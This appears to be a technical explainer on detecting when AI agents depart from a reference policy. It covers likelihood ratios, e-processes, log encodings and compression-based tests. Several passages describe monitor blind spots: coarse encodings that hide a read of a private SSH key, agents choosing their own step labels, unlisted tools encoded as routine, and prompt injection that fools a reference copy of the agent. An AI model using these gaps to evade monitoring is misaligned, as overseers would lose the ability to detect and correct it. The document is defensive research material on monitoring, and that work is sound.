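# Sequential anomaly detection for AI agents without a specified alternative model

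## The monitoring problem and the ideas it rests on

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works on a task by taking a sequence of actions, such as reading a file, searching the web, calling a tool, or running code. Sequential anomaly detection monitors these actions as they happen and raises an alarm when they no longer fit how the agent should behave. The version covered here uses a reference policy, which gives the probability of each next action, given the history, when the agent behaves as intended. It uses no description of how the agent would act if something went wrong.

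The main method compares the reference policy with a general-purpose predictor or, equivalently, a data compressor. If the predictor describes the actions better than the reference policy does, by more than chance would plausibly allow, the monitor raises an alarm. The method builds on older ideas, including sequential analysis, the statistics of data that arrive one piece at a time, which Abraham Wald and others founded in the 1940s and 1950s.

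### What the monitor decides

The agent's log is a sequence of actions x₁, x₂, x₃, and so on. After each action, the monitor either raises an alarm or waits for the next one. The monitor can work from a limited log. *TraceAegis* (2025), a detector for attacks on agents, uses only the tool calls that pass through a network gateway, because prompts and internal reasoning are often confidential. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, treats the alarm as a stopping time, the first moment when a running statistic of the log rises above a threshold. Most of the work in designing a monitor is choosing the statistic and the threshold.

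The null hypothesis is that the reference policy produced every action so far. A departure is any change that makes the agent's action probabilities differ from the reference policy's, and an alternative is a probability model of how the agent acts after it has departed. A false alarm occurs when the monitor raises an alarm although the agent is following the reference policy, and a missed detection occurs when the agent has departed but the monitor raises no alarm. The false-alarm level α caps the probability that an agent following the reference policy *ever* triggers an alarm, however long it runs. Because this limit covers the whole run, it is much stricter than the usual 5% significance level in a scientific paper.

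A small example will serve throughout. An agent has four actions and draws each one independently of the others. (Real agents do not, but the definitions below carry over if every probability is conditional on the history.)

| Action | Reference probability | Departure probability | Ratio, departure to reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| read | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| search | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |
| write | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 |
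| run | 0.05 | 0.15 | 3 |

The agent that has departed from the reference policy runs code three times as often as it would under that policy and reads a little less. No single action shows the departure, because the reference policy allows all four actions.

### Likelihood ratio and KL divergence

If the monitor is given the departure column, it can score each action by the ratio in the last column and multiply the scores as actions arrive. The product is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the whole log under the departure divided by its probability under the reference policy. For the log read, read, run, search, the ratio is 0.8 × 0.8 × 3 × 1 = 1.92, so those four actions are nearly twice as probable under the departure as under the reference policy. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) uses this product to check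 online whether the players of a game are following a specified policy.

If the agent follows the reference policy, the average score per action is 0.50 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 3 = 1. The average is 1 for any alternative the monitor picks, because weighting each ratio q/p by its reference probability p leaves q, and the q's add up to one. So the product of the scores does not grow on average while the agent follows the reference policy.

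Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, interpret the product as a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with one unit, bets on each action at the odds the reference policy implies, and reinvests everything. A large gain is evidence that the odds were wrong. If the alternative is correct, betting by the likelihood ratio maximizes the expected logarithm of the gambler's wealth.

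That expected logarithm has a name. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average evidence per action, in nats (units of natural logarithm), that the true action probabilities give against the reference policy:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln [q(x)/p(x)]

The sum runs over the possible actions. In the example, search and write contribute nothing, and the rest is 0.40 × ln 0.8 + 0.15 × ln 3 = −0.0893 + 0.1648 = 0.0755 nats per action. The divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. While the agent follows the reference policy, the logarithm of the ratio falls by about 0.0566 per action on average. The score therefore drifts down under good behaviour and up under the departure, and a faster rise means earlier detection. Where action probabilities depend on a state, Gauthier and colleagues average the divergence over the states the departed agent visits, so a large change in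 a situation that rarely occurs adds evidence slowly.

### Wald's test and its missing ingredient

In Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the tester updates the likelihood ratio after every observation, rejects the null hypothesis if the ratio rises to an upper threshold, accepts the null if it falls to a lower one, and otherwise takes another observation. Setting the upper threshold to 1/α and the lower to β keeps the probability of a false alarm below α and that of a missed detection below β. If α and β are both 5%, the thresholds are 20 and 0.05.

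The saving in data can be large. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, compare Wald's test with the best possible test of fixed size, on a coin that is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time. At 5% for both errors, the fixed-size test needs 280 tosses. Wald's test stops after about 138 on average when the coin is fair and about 139 when it has the expected bias. (An agent monitor would usually drop the lower threshold. An agent that has behaved well for an hour can still depart in the next minute, so there is no point at which to accept the null hypothesis and go home.)

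But Wald's test computes the numerator of the ratio from an alternative that the tester must specify beforehand. If that alternative is wrong, the test can become slower and less reliable. In the same comparison, when the coin lands heads 55% of the time instead of the specified 60%, the average number of tosses rises to about 235, and the test detects the bias only about half the time.

An error about the kind of bias is worse than that error about its size. Suppose the four-action agent replaces some searches with writes, so that its probabilities become 0.50, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.05. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.104 nats per action, larger than that of the departure in the table. Yet a test built for the table's departure gives search and write the same score of 1, and read and run are as frequent as before. The likelihood ratio therefore has the same distribution as under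 the reference policy, and Wald's test at the 5% level accepts the reference policy at least 95% of the time.

### Why agents seldom come with an alternative

One number describes every possible departure for a coin, but there is no complete description of the departures for agents, because the causes differ and leave different traces. An attacker may hijack an agent with instructions hidden in a web page it reads, and then choose its new behaviour. Among ordinary faults, *TrajAD* (2026) mentions agents that invent invalid tool parameters, fall into endless loops, or take redundant steps that look sensible one at a time. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) adds agents that wander off to an irrelevant tool or hand over to the wrong fellow agent, and external tools that fail without reporting an error. A provider may update the underlying model, which can shift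 every probability slightly. An agent with a misaligned goal, one its operators did not intend, might depart from its normal behaviour only when an opportunity arises.

Some failures are omissions, where the agent doesn't do something it should. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that an omission barely changes the shape of a run, since the remaining steps look like ordinary text and tool use. A detector built to catch loops therefore has little signal to detect in these runs.

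Because the precise strategy of a deviating agent is rarely known in advance, Gauthier and colleagues average the likelihood ratio over a collection of plausible deviations. This helps a good deal if someone can write the collection down. Defining the alternative as "anything except the reference policy" removes the need for a collection, but it includes departures too small for any test to find in a reasonable time. Gauthier and colleagues face this difficulty when they test whether players are in equilibrium (a state in which no player gains by changing strategy alone), and they address it by requiring deviations of at least some fixed size. A monitor without a named alternative can still meet its false-alarm guarantee exactly, but it cannot guarantee catching every departure by a deadline.

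### Two neighbouring tasks

Much of the work on agent failures is supervised, meaning that it learns from examples of failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* notes that supervised detectors can do well when failure labels are plentiful, but need those labels both for training and for choosing between models. *TrajAD* creates its own failures by perturbing good runs and letting them continue from the altered step. Both approaches rely on failures specified in advance, and how well they detect failures unlike those examples is an open question.

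Some sequential methods also belong in this group. Sadhuka and colleagues' *E-valuator* (2025) uses a verifier, a model that estimates after each step whether the agent is on course for a correct answer, and runs a test much like Wald's on the verifier's scores. As *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes it, the null hypothesis is that the scores come from successful runs and the alternative is that they come from unsuccessful ones. The running statistic is the ratio of the two probability densities, and the method raises an alarm when it reaches 1/α. This is a sensible design for anyone with labelled runs from which to estimate both densities. Because the densities are estimated, though, the guarantee on false alarms is no longer exact and holds only with high probability over the calibration sample.

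The other neighbouring task is judging whether an action is harmful. Xie distinguishes the question "Is this answer good?" from "Has the system's behavior changed?", and a departure test addresses only the second. A new tool or a new group of users may change how an agent acts for innocent reasons, and the monitor will still be right to raise an alarm. Conversely, if the reference policy itself runs a dangerous command one time in twenty, the monitor has nothing to detect in an agent that runs it equally often.

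### Probability as code length

The monitor still needs a numerator for its likelihood ratio, and data compression can supply one. A code gives each symbol a string of bits, and a good code gives short strings to common symbols. For example, if A, B and C have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the code A = 0, B = 10, C = 11 uses one bit for A and two for each of the others. The length of each string is minus the base-2 logarithm of its symbol's probability. The same holds for whole sequences. The message CCAC has probability 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/128, and its code is 2 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 7 bits long.

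A second code, C = 0, A = 10, B = 11, suits a source that produces C half the time. It encodes the same message in 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 5 bits, two fewer than the first code, and the second source makes the message 2² = 4 times as probable as the first source does. The saving in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the two sources.

Any probability model yields a code, and where the ideal lengths are not whole numbers, arithmetic coding comes within two bits of the ideal for the entire sequence. Conversely, the codeword lengths of any unambiguously decodable code satisfy Kraft's inequality, which means that the sum of 2 to the power minus each length is at most one. These powers can therefore be treated as probabilities, though they may sum to less than one, so every compressor implicitly contains a probability model.

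In the running example, a code built for the reference policy uses 4.32 bits for a run and 1 bit for a read, while a code built for the departure uses 2.74 and 1.32. Over a long log generated under the departure, the reference code averages 1.980 bits per action and the departure code 1.871. The difference of 0.109 bits is the earlier KL divergence of 0.0755 nats, converted to bits by dividing by ln 2. To exploit this difference, the monitor needs a code that gets close to 1.871 bits per action without being given the departure probabilities. Universal codes are designed to do this by learning the statistics of a source as they encode it.

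### Checking after every action

A conventional fixed-sample test uses an amount of data chosen in advance. It rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value (the probability, if the null is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed) is at most 5%. Repeating such a test after each of an agent's actions quickly raises the overall probability of a false alarm above 5%.

Suppose the monitor counts runs and raises an alarm whenever the count is improbably high at the 5% level for the current length of the log. If the first action is a run, the p-value is exactly 0.05 and the monitor raises an alarm, so a well-behaved agent already has a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm after one action. From the second action to the seventh, two runs are enough, which brings the probability of a false alarm so far to 8.1%. From the eighth to the sixteenth, it takes three runs, and the probability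 reaches 10.3%. Each test has a false alarm rate of at most 5% at a single length chosen beforehand, but the monitor tests at every length, and each test is another chance for a false alarm.

How much repeated testing raises the false-positive rate depends on how often and how long one looks. Klim McPherson calculated in 1974 that ten unadjusted looks at a clinical trial raise a 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. For A/B tests, which compare two versions of a web page, Miller gives a rate of 26.1% in *How Not To Run an A/B Test* when the experimenter tests after every observation. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) note in *Always Valid Inference* that, with unlimited data, anyone who stops at the first p-value below the threshold will reject a true null hypothesis with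 probability 100%.

This mistake still occurs in AI monitoring. Operators often have one language model, the judge, score the output of another, and repeatedly test whether the judge's scores have drifted from human scores. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran the usual version, a 5% test on a rolling window repeated at each new observation, and got false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing changed. On streams with a real change, 16 of the test's 60 detections came before the change.

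When the number of looks is known, a stricter threshold can correct the inflated false-alarm rate. In McPherson's example, testing at 1.07% each time brings the overall rate back to 5%, but he insisted that the protocol fix the number and timing of the looks in advance. An agent's log has no agreed length, and operators want to check it after every action. They need a score whose false-alarm guarantee holds whenever they stop, which is the defining property of an e-process.

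## Turning an agent's log into symbols with reference probabilities

Such a score compares two probabilities of the same action, so the monitor needs a log made of symbols that have probabilities. Raw agent logs contain file paths, search queries, shell commands and pages of tool output, and few entries repeat exactly. An encoding is a rule that converts each entry into one symbol from a finite alphabet. The people who write this rule often don't notice that it also determines which departures the monitor can detect.

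### What to record

For each tool call, an operator can usually record the tool's name, the arguments, the target (the file, web address or account the call acts on), the result and the time. Many agents call their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface whose traffic an operator can record without access to the model. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) uses the tool names, arguments and responses in this traffic.

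Results need separate treatment because the agent does not choose them. The probability of a run is the product of the agent's action probabilities and the probabilities of the environment's responses. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) points out that the environment's probabilities cancel when one divides the run's probability under one agent by its probability under another. Results can therefore stay out of the alphabet and serve only as part of the history on which the next action depends. However, the monitor will then miss a false result from a compromised server if the agent reacts to it as the reference policy would.

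Timing is hard to encode for different reasons. The gap between two calls is continuous, so an encoding has to bin it. The gap also depends on how busy the tool's server is, so a monitor with timing symbols may raise an alarm because of server or network delays rather than the agent's behavior. The published encodings described below leave timing out of the alphabet.

### Choosing an alphabet

The simplest alphabet uses only tool names, which works well when the agent has few tools. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) needed only 9 symbols, most of them function names, for one set of coding runs, and 42 for a telecom customer-service agent with a much richer set of tools. But tool names can produce a huge alphabet. Zavrak counts 2,084 tools in ATBench, a safety benchmark of 1,000 agent runs. The median run has only two or three tool calls, so few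 of those names can recur often enough to estimate their probabilities. Cho and colleagues' rules reduce the same benchmark to 14 symbols.

An alphabet can also combine the tool with a class of argument, such as "read a file inside the project" and "read a file outside it". Hand-made categories instead group several actions together. They suit agents that type shell commands, which may have no tool name. For the coding agent SWE-agent, Cho and colleagues sort the commands into search, navigate, edit, execute and submit. They add categories for user and assistant messages, then subdivide by message type, which gives 24 symbols.

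Another option is to learn an automaton from past logs and use its states. An automaton is a set of states joined by arrows, with each arrow labelled by a symbol. Cho and colleagues first arrange all the logged sequences in a tree, where runs share a branch until their actions differ. They then merge all points reached by the same symbol. For example, in the run "search, edit, search, execute", the two searches become one state, and the path from search to edit and back becomes a loop. The resulting automaton has one state for each symbol plus a start state.

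Such a state records only the last symbol, so it contains no more information than that symbol. Cho and colleagues confirm this on all twelve of their datasets, where the automaton's next-step predictions agree to within 0.0009 bits with those of a simple table of adjacent pairs. The automaton is a tidy way to store the context for a prediction, but the quality of the prediction still depends mainly on the choice of symbols.

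A finer alphabet reveals more departures, though it also gives the universal code more probabilities to learn, which lengthens the detection delay.

### What a coarse alphabet hides

Suppose the four-action agent from the running example is fixing a bug in a program that handles dates. The coarse encoding keeps only the tool name, while the finer one also splits reads by whether the file belongs to the project.

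| Step | Logged action | Coarse symbol | Finer symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search for "parse_date" in src/ | search | search |
| 2 | read src/dates.py | read | read-project |
| 3 | write src/dates.py | write | write |
| 4 | read tests/test_dates.py | read | read-project |
| 5 | run the tests | run | run |

A second run differs in only one argument. At step 4, the agent reads ~/.ssh/id_rsa, a file that commonly holds a user's private login key. The coarse log is still search, read, write, read, run, with the same reference probability of 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.15 × 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.00056, so no test on those symbols can distinguish the two runs. In the finer log, step 4 becomes read-outside. If the reference policy divides its 0.50 for reads into 0.49 inside the project and 0.01 outside, the altered run is 1/49 as probable as the normal one.

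The same loss appears in the KL divergence. Suppose the agent departs from the reference by reading outside the project in 10% of its actions and inside it in 40%. Reads still make up half of all actions, so the divergence under the coarse encoding is zero. Under the finer encoding it is 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.49) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.01) = −0.081 + 0.230 = 0.149 nats per action, about twice the divergence of the original departure in the running example.

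Merging symbols never raises the KL divergence, and leaves it unchanged only if the merged symbols all have the same ratio of departure probability to reference probability. Search and write both have a ratio of 1 in the original departure, so merging them does not change the divergence. The same merger reduces it to zero for the agent that replaces searches with writes. Whether a merger is harmless depends on the departure, which the monitor's designer does not know.

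Real attacks often leave the tool names unchanged. Zavrak trained supervised detectors on RAS-Eval, a benchmark whose attackers mostly alter the arguments and responses of tool calls rather than the choice of tool. Zavrak scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked session above a random normal one (0.5 is chance). A detector that used tool names, response lengths and a hash of the arguments reached 0.640, while one that used the text of arguments and responses reached 0.917. Zavrak could not rule out that some of this gap came from differences in style between language models, since the attacked sessions all came from one model and the normal ones from eight.

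The hash, a number computed from the arguments, nearly always changes when they change, but it added little because it contains no information about their meaning. An encoding should group arguments by a property that matters, such as whether a path leaves the project. Even the content-based detector did poorly when the attacker changed only the arguments, catching 37% of those sessions in one test, against 87% when the attacker changed both arguments and responses. Swapping one file path for another barely alters the text, but a rule about which directories belong to the project would separate the two paths.

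### Two published encodings

*Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) encodes each step of an agent's run as one of four letters: X for exploring, E for executing, P for planning and V for verifying. The data are 3,015 steps from 347 runs of DunCrew, an agent system that runs on the user's own device. Of these steps, 46.6% are X, 37.5% are E, 12.6% are P and 3.3% are V.

The letter can depend on earlier steps. Reading a new file is X, but reading a file that the agent has just written is V, and so is running tests after a write. Most other tool calls, including calls to tools the rules do not list, become E. Under these rules the date-fixing run becomes X-X-E-X-V whether the agent reads the test file or the private key. P is also a problem for a monitor because the agent's own language model assigns that letter, so a departed agent could choose how to label its steps.

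Deng tabulates how often each letter follows each other letter. V follows E 2.1% of the time, for instance. The table defines a first-order Markov chain, a model in which the next symbol depends only on the current one, but Deng does not test whether such a chain fits the runs. The frequencies also do not carry over to other systems. In 2,000 public runs of SWE-agent, V follows E 54.2% of the time in runs that solved the task and 28.1% in those that did not. P never occurs in these runs because every turn must contain a command.

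*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) adds the missing check of whether a Markov chain fits the agent's log. It describes each step by features such as tool type and whether the step is a retry, groups similar steps into clusters, and fits a Markov chain to the sequence of clusters. The chain must then pass two tests. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the predicted and observed distributions of the number of steps to success. The Akaike information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalizes extra parameters, compares the chain with a second-order one, where the next cluster depends on the last two.

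| Where the synthetic traces came from | Sets tested | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| A known first-order chain | 30 | 30 |
| A known second-order chain | 15 | 0 |
| Chains fitted to summaries of seven agent frameworks | 7 | 7 |
| New chains imitating those frameworks, tested on held-out traces | 7 | 7 |

The perfect score for the seven frameworks does not show that real agents are Markov, as the paper acknowledges, because all of those traces came from simulated Markov chains. How many real traces would pass is unknown. The time-to-success test on its own accepted all 15 second-order sets, so a model can match the length of runs and still get the order of actions wrong.

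Cho and colleagues' predictions on real logs suggest that one symbol of memory is often too little. On SWE-agent runs, their first-order automaton needs 1.071 bits per action, while a predictor trained on sequences of up to seven symbols needs 0.687. If a monitor used the first-order chain as its reference, a predictor with a longer memory would have an advantage of 0.38 bits per action even when the agent was behaving normally. With an alarm threshold at a likelihood ratio of 20, or 4.3 bits, that advantage could trigger a false alarm in about a dozen actions.

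### Writing the reference policy by hand

The reference probabilities can come from a written stochastic policy, from a language model's own token probabilities, or from frequencies in past logs. A written policy is the cleanest source. It specifies the probability of each action in each situation, and the software that selects the agent's actions draws from those probabilities, so the null hypothesis is exactly true while the software works as intended. The column of reference probabilities in the running example is a policy of this kind.

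Writing down the reference probabilities works for simple agents and programs that choose at random between a few options, but nobody can do it accurately for a language model that is fixing bugs. An ordinary permission list is not a substitute, because it specifies which actions the agent may take but not how often it should take them.

### Reading probabilities from a language model

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a command is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Teacher forcing finds this probability for a logged action by giving the model the history and then the command, token by token, and recording each token's probability. Fujikawa and colleagues used this method to score 10,388 logged steps with each of 100 models, without running those models in the environment.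 A monitor's prompt and sampling settings have to match the deployed agent's, since both affect the probabilities.

An action's probability is hard to compute because an agent can usually write the same action in many ways. It can read src/dates.py with "cat src/dates.py", "cat ./src/dates.py", a "head" command with a large enough line count, or a short Python script. The action's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all such wordings, and their number has no clear limit. *CausalPlan* (2025), a planning method for cooperating agents, handles a simpler case. Its model sometimes writes the action put_onion_in_pot with brackets, a full stop or different capitals, so the method removes these differences and adds the probabilities together, but only for the variants that appear in its samples.

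Leaving out wordings when calculating an action's reference probability biases the monitor towards false alarms. Suppose a read has probability 0.50, divided between two wordings with probabilities 0.30 and 0.20, and the monitor uses only the probability of the wording in the log. A predictor that gives "read" its correct probability of 0.50 then assigns every read either 1.67 or 2.5 times the reference probability, so a well-behaved agent will soon trigger an alarm.

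One remedy is a grammar that allows only one wording per action, but the deployed agent must use the same grammar. Fujikawa and colleagues found that adding a grammar to their scoring barely changed their map of how similar the models are. But their method subtracts each model's average log-likelihood, which removes any error that lowers all of a model's log-likelihoods equally. In a monitor, that error would accumulate with each action. Another remedy is to monitor the exact tokens, which requires the competing predictor to predict tokens too.

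Sampling avoids the sum. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) draws many outputs from a model, maps each to an action by a fixed rule, and counts how often each action appears. This also works when the provider hides the token probabilities, as the providers of claude-v1.3 and gpt-4 did at the time. But the estimates are poor for rare actions. With 1,000 samples, an action of probability 0.001 has a 37% chance of never appearing. The monitor would also need a new set of samples for every step of the log.

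A single string can have many token sequences, because the model can split the same word at different places. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that summing the probabilities of all these sequences is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a large class of puzzles, and no efficient method is known. In practice, differences in tokenization matter much less than differences in wording. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* that ignoring the alternatives changes the log-likelihood by at most 0.5% in most cases, with larger gaps for text full of long, complex words. Even 0.5% could matter on a long log, since 0.5% of 1,000 nats is 5 nats, and about 3 nats is enough for a likelihood ratio of 20. If the log stores the agent's actual tokens and the competing predictor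 scores the same tokens, the sum is unnecessary.

Agents also tend to write out their reasoning before they act, and the probability of the action changes as they do. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) measured this with a choice of four actions. Before any reasoning, the model assigned an average probability of 0.34 to the action it eventually took, not far above the 0.25 of a random guess. The monitor's designer therefore has to decide whether to condition on the reasoning. If it counts as history, an agent that first reasons toward reading the private key may then read it with high probability, and the action gives little evidence. If it is left out, the reference probability becomes an average over all the reasoning the model might have produced, which the designer can again estimate only by sampling.

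Scoring the reasoning and the action together is exact, but the score mostly reflects the reasoning. *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that the total log-probability of the reasoning tokens was much larger in magnitude than that of the action tokens, because there are many more reasoning tokens.

A frozen copy of the agent's own model, used as the reference, can also miss an attack that arrives through the history. If the agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and the copy is given the same page, the copy may also give the hijacked action a high probability. The copy can still reveal a change in the model, the prompt or the sampling settings.

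### Counting actions in past logs

Frequencies need no access to the model. The operator encodes a set of runs believed to be normal and counts how often each symbol follows each context. Cho and colleagues add one to every count, so that nothing in the alphabet gets probability zero:

P(a | context) = (count of a in the context + 1) / (total count in the context + number of symbols)

Deng's table shows why this is needed. In the DunCrew runs, P never follows P, although P occurs 379 times. If another symbol followed each of those 379, the formula would put the probability of P following P at 1/(379 + 4), or 0.26%. The probability should be low but not zero, because an agent can plan twice in a row.

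The number of runs needed depends on the rarest transition that matters. Cho and colleagues calculate that seeing all 51 of SWE-agent's transitions at least once with 95% confidence takes about 693 independent runs, if each transition occurs in at least 1% of runs. Seeing a transition once does not give a reliable estimate of its probability, and errors in learned probabilities can cause false alarms.

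Frequencies also depend on the task. Zavrak's detector without text features had an AUROC of 0.898 on tasks it had trained on but only 0.640 on new ones, apparently because it had learned which tools belong to which task. Counts pooled over tasks as different as bug fixes and holiday bookings may not describe either accurately, so the context should include the task wherever the log records it.

### Unseen and forbidden actions

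Any log eventually contains an action that has no symbol or that has probability zero under the reference policy. A zero probability in the denominator makes the likelihood ratio infinite, which triggers an alarm. Whether that alarm is correct depends on why the probability is zero.

If the reference policy forbids the action, a hard rule should raise an alarm immediately. This uses none of the false-alarm level α, because an agent that follows the reference policy never takes the action. The rule fits a written policy, or an agent whose grammar makes the action impossible.

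If an action has zero probability only because it never appeared in the logs, a hard rule will penalize it just for being new. Adding one to the counts gives known symbols a nonzero probability in new contexts. For actions outside the alphabet, the designer can reserve a symbol, "other", with a small fixed probability such as 0.001, and multiply the remaining probabilities by 0.999 so that the total is still one. The reference code then uses about 10 bits for an unlisted action. If the alternative gives "other" a probability of 0.10, one unlisted action multiplies the score by 100.

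The false-alarm guarantee then depends on 0.001 being the right probability for unlisted actions. If a well-behaved agent takes unlisted actions once in a hundred steps, and the alternative keeps the other actions in their usual proportions, the average score per action is about 1.9 instead of 1. Past logs can help set this probability. On SWE-agent, Cho and colleagues' automaton covered nearly every step after a few hundred runs, but rare commands kept adding new states.

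The four-letter encoding does the opposite and labels an unlisted tool E unless its arguments look like a read. E makes up 37.5% of all steps and has an average code length of about 1.4 bits, so the encoding treats the agent's most unusual possible action as routine work.

### Fixing the encoding in advance

The designer must fix the alphabet, the rules and the reference probabilities before monitoring begins, because an encoding chosen after seeing the log can make any action look suspicious. Suppose a well-behaved agent opens one of 100 files, each equally likely. After seeing which file it opened, an analyst creates a symbol for that file and compares its reference probability of 0.01 with an alternative probability of 0.50. The ratio is 50, which exceeds the threshold of 20 for a 5% false-alarm level. The same thing would happen with any other file, so the actual false-alarm rate is 100%.

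The same applies to less obvious choices. If software re-clusters the steps every night, yesterday's symbol 3 may mean something else today, and the old reference probabilities no longer apply to it. Rules that depend on the past, such as Deng's rule for rereading a newly written file, are safe if they stay fixed and use only the history and the current action. An operator who finds a useful new distinction during monitoring can adopt it, but only for actions the agent has not yet taken.

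## Testing a finished log by compressing it

Once the log is a sequence of symbols with fixed reference probabilities, the monitor needs a rule for deciding whether the reference policy produced it. The easiest case is a finished log, such as the log of last night's run, which the monitor tests once. Ryabko and Astola's *Universal Codes as a Basis for Time Series Testing* proposes a test for this case that works with any lossless compressor.

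Let p(x) be the probability of the whole log x under the reference policy, and L(x) the number of bits that a chosen code uses for it. A code built for the reference policy would use −log₂ p(x) bits. The test rejects the reference policy when the chosen code saves more than log₂(1/α) bits:

−log₂ p(x) − L(x) > log₂(1/α)

The threshold is 4.32 bits for a false-alarm level of 5%, 6.64 for 1% and 9.97 for 0.1%, regardless of log length or alphabet size. The saving is in effect the base-2 logarithm of a likelihood ratio, with the code's model as the alternative.

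### A log of 200 actions

Suppose the four-action agent has taken 200 actions: 80 reads, 60 searches, 30 writes and 30 runs. These are exactly the proportions of the departure in the running example, but the monitor doesn't know that. It uses the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator, which predicts each action from its past count plus one half:

P(next action is a) = (count of a so far + 1/2) / (number of actions so far + 2)

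Ryabko (2008), in *Applications of Universal Source Coding to Statistical Analysis of Time Series*, gives the general formula, in which the 2 is half the size of the alphabet. Any first action has probability 0.5/2 = 0.25. If it is a read, the probability that the second action is also a read rises to 1.5/3 = 0.50, and the probability of each other action falls to 0.5/3 = 0.17.

The KT probability of the whole log is the product of these predictions. The 80 reads contribute the numerators 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 79.5, wherever they occur in the log. The numerators for the other actions follow the same pattern, and the denominators run from 2 to 201.

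| Action | Count | Reference bits per action | Reference bits in total | log₂ of the KT numerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read | 80 | 1.000 | 80.0 | 390.8 |
| search | 60 | 1.737 | 104.2 | 268.4 |
| write | 30 | 2.737 | 82.1 | 104.4 |
| run | 30 | 4.322 | 129.7 | 104.4 |
| **Total** | 200 | | 396.0 | 868.0 |

The base-2 logarithm of the denominators' product is 1253.0, so the KT code length is 1253.0 − 868.0 = 385.0 bits. The reference code needs 396.0. The saving of 11.0 bits exceeds 6.64, and the test rejects the reference policy at the 1% level. (The monitor never has to write a compressed file, because it needs only the length.)

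A code built for the true departure would have used 374.2 bits and saved 21.8. The KT estimator used 10.8 bits more than that code because it had to learn the proportions from the log, and this excess is called its redundancy.

### Why the false-alarm bound holds for any code

The bound is easiest to see when the reference policy is a fair coin, which makes all binary logs of a given length equally probable. A code can give short codewords to only a few of these logs, because there are few short strings. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* counts the strings to show that the probability of shortening a log by more than k bits is below 2^−k, which for 20 bits is less than one in a million.

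For other reference policies, Kraft's inequality replaces the counting. Take any log that the test rejects. The rejection rule rearranges to

p(x) < α × 2^−L(x)

We now sum both sides over all rejected logs of the given length. The left side becomes the probability that an agent following the reference policy triggers an alarm. The right side becomes α times the sum of 2^−L(x) over the rejected logs. By Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2^−L(x) over all possible logs of that length is at most one, so the probability of a false alarm is at most α. Ryabko, Astola and Gammerman prove the bound in essentially this way in *Application of Kolmogorov complexity and universal codes to identity testing*. It also appears in *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game* (2008) as the "no-hypercompression inequality".

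The proof works for any code that a receiver can decode unambiguously, including zip. A badly designed compressor will miss departures from the reference policy, but it cannot raise the false-alarm rate above α. The proof also allows any reference policy, including one that has a long memory or changes over time, as long as the policy's probabilities are right. The bound still holds when the actions depend on tool results, because the environment's probabilities cancel from the comparison.

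The operator must choose the code before seeing the log. Trying four compressors and keeping the shortest output gives a well-behaved agent four chances to trigger a false alarm. Ryabko and Astola's solution is to average the probabilities implied by the four codes and treat the average as a single code. Its output is at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits longer than the shortest of the four, and the false-alarm bound applies to this code unchanged.

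The operator must also fix the length of the log in advance, because some codes lose their guarantee under continuous monitoring. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives the example of the normalized maximum likelihood code, whose probabilities depend on the final length.

A rejection is evidence against the reference policy, but not evidence that the agent works the way the code's model does. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) makes this point about zip. If zip can compress supposedly random bits, the bits are not random, but this does not show that zip's implicit model generated them.

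### Universal codes and missed detections

A code that never compresses anything satisfies the false-alarm bound perfectly and is useless. To detect departures of an unknown kind, the monitor needs a universal code. Ryabko and Astola call a code universal if, for every stationary ergodic source q, its redundancy per symbol goes to zero with probability one as the log grows:

[L(x) + log₂ q(x)] / t → 0

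Here t is the number of symbols in the log. The total redundancy may keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than the log.

If q is the departed agent's true action model, the saving splits into two parts:

−log₂ p(x) − L(x) = log₂ [q(x)/p(x)] − redundancy

The log-likelihood ratio grows in proportion to the length of the log, by 0.109 bits per action in the running example, which is the KL divergence of the departure. With ten times as many actions in the same proportions, the ratio would be 218 bits and the KT redundancy would be about 16 bits. The saving would then be about 202 bits, while the threshold would still be 6.64 bits. As the log grows, the saving eventually passes any fixed threshold, so the probability of a missed detection goes to zero.

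Ryabko and Astola's theorem guarantees this under specific conditions:

- The alphabet is finite.
- The departed agent is a stationary ergodic source that differs from the reference policy.
- The reference policy is itself stationary and ergodic and has finite memory, so that its next-action probabilities depend on at most some fixed number of previous symbols.

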